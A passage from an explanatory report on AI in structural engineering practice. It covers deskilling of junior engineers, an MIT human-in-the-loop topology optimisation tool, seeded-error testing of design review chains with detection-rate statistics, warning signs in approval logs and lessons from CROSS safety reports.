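This kind of review assumes that engineers can estimate a beam's utilisation from the drawings. IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* warns that firms may deskill younger engineers if AI does the work graduates used to do. It proposes withholding the tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process themselves.

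In *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, University of Florida professor Prevatt (2026) doubts that skill in separate tasks is enough. Prevatt argues that judgment comes from following a problem through design and construction and then seeing how the structure performs. A firm that splits this work between software and people may produce adequate drawings for years while each engineer understands less, and it would notice the loss only when it needed the skill. This argument rests on experience rather than measurement, but the fall in detection among Polish endoscopists after their clinics introduced AI gives it some indirect support.

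The review procedure can give junior engineers some practice. A junior engineer can make a blind estimate and a hand calculation alongside the official checker, then compare all three answers. This keeps graduates calculating in a firm where AI sizes most of the beams, though it doesn't replace following a building to completion.

### Steering the design while the software generates it

Review at the end comes late if the software was working towards the wrong goal. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have built a system that lets a person intervene midway (Ha, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures*, Communications Engineering). The system uses topology optimisation, in which software calculates where to place a limited amount of material within a given space, usually to make the structure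 as stiff as possible.

The optimiser pauses after 50 rounds, when the structure's layout is visible. An AI model marks a region the engineer may want to change. The engineer accepts, moves or ignores the mark, then sets a larger minimum thickness in the region they choose. The optimiser runs again and searches for a layout that meets the new requirement, perhaps by replacing three thin members with two thick ones.

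In the main example, an L-shaped bracket, the longest member was in compression and buckled first. The user spent 15 seconds adjusting the marked region and tripled its minimum thickness. This raised the bracket's buckling load by 39% and increased the design time from 329 to 344 seconds. The optimiser was set to maximise stiffness and did not account for buckling. An engineer who knows that long thin members buckle supplied the missing requirement, which checking the design against the original goal would not have revealed.

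The bracket's total material stayed the same, so thickening one member made others thinner. The published comparison gives the buckling load but not the utilisation of the members that became thinner. On a real structure, the verifier would have to recompute every member after such an intervention, as it would after a change proposed by the AI.

Reviewers also need to be cautious about the AI's marks. Ha and colleagues had no records of real engineers' choices, so they trained the model on artificial ones that always picked the longest member or, in a second version, the joint where the most members meet. The model therefore predicts where a user would want a change rather than calculating where the structure is weak. Its agreement with the artificial choices averaged 0.58 for members and 0.45 for joints, where 1 is perfect agreement, partly because some of those choices were themselves wrong.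 An engineer who looks only at the marked region could make an error of omission by missing a weak member outside it.

Ha and colleagues leave studies with human users to future work, so nobody yet knows whether engineers who steer this way produce safer designs. A Princeton project did run a user study, and *AI-driven human-in-the-loop structural optimization of gridshells* (2026) reports that participants obtained sets of designs that matched their individual preferences. Matching preferences is a different goal from finding errors. Winn reports in *New AI 'copilot' lets engineers guide structural designs as algorithms create them* that users of the MIT system can so far only make regions thicker or thinner.

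Steering a design helps an engineer exercise responsible charge, because the engineer makes decisions while the design is taking shape. For the same reason, that engineer belongs at the start of the approval chain and can't also be the design's independent checker.

### Planting errors in the chain

A firm can measure its detection rate with planted (seeded) errors. These should include changes that reduce the margin directly and changes that reduce it indirectly, and some should be errors that only a person can catch.

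| Planted change | Kind | Who should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Live-load factor of 1.5 instead of 1.6 in the AI's proposal | Direct | Review program |
| Live load cut from 15 to 12 kN/m together with a smaller section | Indirect | Review program |
| Client's letter for 12 kN/m that refers to another floor | Indirect | Checker |
| Beam ends fixed in the baseline, although the drawn connections can rotate | Indirect | Checker |
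| Load case for roof machinery missing from the baseline | Indirect | Checker or engineer of record |
| Four bolts in the shop drawing instead of six | Indirect | Whoever compares the shop drawings with the design |

The first two are tests of software, and a firm can run thousands of variations automatically. The others take engineers' time, so they have to be few and well chosen. A test that uses only wrong factors would mostly confirm that the review program works.

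Planting errors in a real project is dangerous unless somebody controls it tightly:

1. A custodian outside the review team, such as the quality manager, plants each error in a copy of the design and keeps the list. A second person holds a duplicate.
2. The release program stores the hash of every planted version and refuses to issue it.
3. Reviewers know that the firm runs such tests, but not when or in which changes.
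4. The custodian reveals the error as soon as a reviewer objects to it or the last signer is ready to accept. This has to happen before anyone applies a seal and before anything goes to a regulator or a contractor.
5. Two people confirm that the number of errors withdrawn equals the number planted. The genuine version then goes through its own full review, since the signatures on the planted copy do not cover it.

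A planted error should count as caught only if the reviewer refused the change because of that error. The custodian should also track how often reviewers refuse sound changes, because a reviewer who refused everything would refuse every change with a planted error.

Airports have long tested their screeners this way. Software inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener soon after the decision that the threat was fictitious. This gives screeners practice at recognising things that almost never appear in real luggage and lets the airport measure each person's detection rate. Quick feedback would be just as useful to an engineer, who may otherwise wait years to learn of a missed error.

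The comparison is limited because a screener judges a bag in seconds and can face many test images in a month, while a structural check may take most of an hour. A fictitious gun also disappears from the screen, but a beam with a planted error stays in a file that someone could build from. Testing makes errors more common than in ordinary work, and people find common errors more easily than rare ones, so the measured detection rate is probably somewhat too high.

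### How many trials a firm needs

The calculation used for the GKN Aerospace trial also works here, with each caught error counted as a success. If a chain misses none of 30 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the miss rate is below 2% at the same confidence takes 149 planted errors with no misses. Dividing 3 by the number of planted errors approximates the upper limit, giving 10% for 30 errors.

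| Result | Highest miss rate compatible with it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 misses in 15 | 18% |
| 0 misses in 30 | 10% |
| 1 miss in 30 | 15% |
| 3 misses in 30 | 24% |
| 0 misses in 150 | 2% |

If a firm wants to show a miss rate below 2%, a single missed error raises the total number of trials it needs from 149 to 236.

If a typical design office reviews 1,000 changes a year and plants errors in 3% of them, it gets 30 trials a year and needs five years to reach 150. By then it will have replaced its AI tool several times. Pooling the results of ten checkers is faster but gives only their average. If each checker has 15 trials, that average could be good even if one of them missed most of the planted errors.

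Thirty trials with planted errors are enough to reveal a bad chain of checks. If checkers catch 21 of the 30, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 85%. That interval is too wide to tell whether this year's procedure is better than last year's, but it rules out the 95% detection rate that a manager might have assumed. The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the same checkers found 14 real errors over the period, there were probably about 20 in total and six got through, assuming that the planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones.

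That assumption is the method's main weakness, because the statistics cover only the kinds of error the custodian thought to plant.

### Warning signs in the approval log

Between tests, the review software can record signs that people have stopped checking. These signs take almost no effort to collect, but each has innocent explanations.

A high approval rate is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many unsafe changes reach the checker. Suppose a checker accepts 200 changes in a row. If 5 in 100 of the changes reaching the checker are unsafe, the chance that all 200 were safe is about 1 in 30,000, so the checker almost certainly missed at least one unsafe change. But if the verifier had already removed most unsafe changes, leaving only 1 in 200, the chance that all 200 were safe is 37%.

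If an independent calculation takes 40 minutes and the log shows an approval after 90 seconds, the checker didn't do the calculation in that time. They may have done it earlier from a printed drawing, and asking them would settle it. A long review proves even less, because the checker may have left the screen open while away.

If the log shows no refusals, it can mean that nobody objects to anything, or that checkers telephone the designer and settle problems before they are logged. Settling problems by telephone may work well, but it leaves no record of the objections, so the firm should ask checkers to log informal ones too.

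The same comment on 40 approvals suggests that the checker copied it, which may be reasonable if the 40 beams are identical. A copied comment that names the wrong beam or quotes the wrong load is much stronger evidence of inadequate review, because the checker can't have compared the comment with the proposed change.

The checker's blind estimates in the first step of the review should also differ from the AI's figures, sometimes by 10% or more. If they match to two decimal places week after week, the checker has probably found a way to see the AI's answer first.

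A firm should use these signs to choose which approvals a second engineer rechecks. If it turns the signs into targets, checkers can meet them by refusing one harmless change a week, leaving the screen open and varying their wording.

### Reports from outside the firm

Errors that nobody in the firm has thought of may already have happened elsewhere. CROSS, a British scheme for confidential reports on structural and fire safety, collects such cases. Professionals report what went wrong, and CROSS removes identifying details and publishes the report with an expert panel's comments. According to Livesey (2025), in *What we're learning from CROSS*, the scheme has published more than 1,000 reports in 20 years. The same problems keep recurring, including poor communication, weak checking and gaps in competence.

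In one reported case, the upper walls of a house did not line up with those below, so a concrete slab had to carry them. To save time, the designer modelled the masonry walls as slim concrete ones. The software treated these walls as stiff beams that helped hold up the slab, so it underestimated both the slab's sag and the steel it needed. The slab ended up with less than half the required reinforcement, cracked, and needed significant strengthening. Nobody had made a basic hand calculation or independently reviewed the model.

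No AI was involved, but an AI that builds its own computer models could easily take the same shortcut. A verifier that reused the model would repeat the error. A custodian can base a test on the report by deliberately submitting a model that treats a masonry wall as concrete and seeing whether a checker asks why the slab needs so little steel.

Reports to CROSS are voluntary, so they can't show how common an error is or whether a firm's own chain would catch it. IStructE recommends that firms set up their own way to raise concerns about AI tools, with an anonymous option, a way to shut down an unsafe tool, and a record of the projects the same error may have affected. That record matters most when a planted error reveals a blind spot, because the firm then has to check earlier designs for real errors of the same kind.
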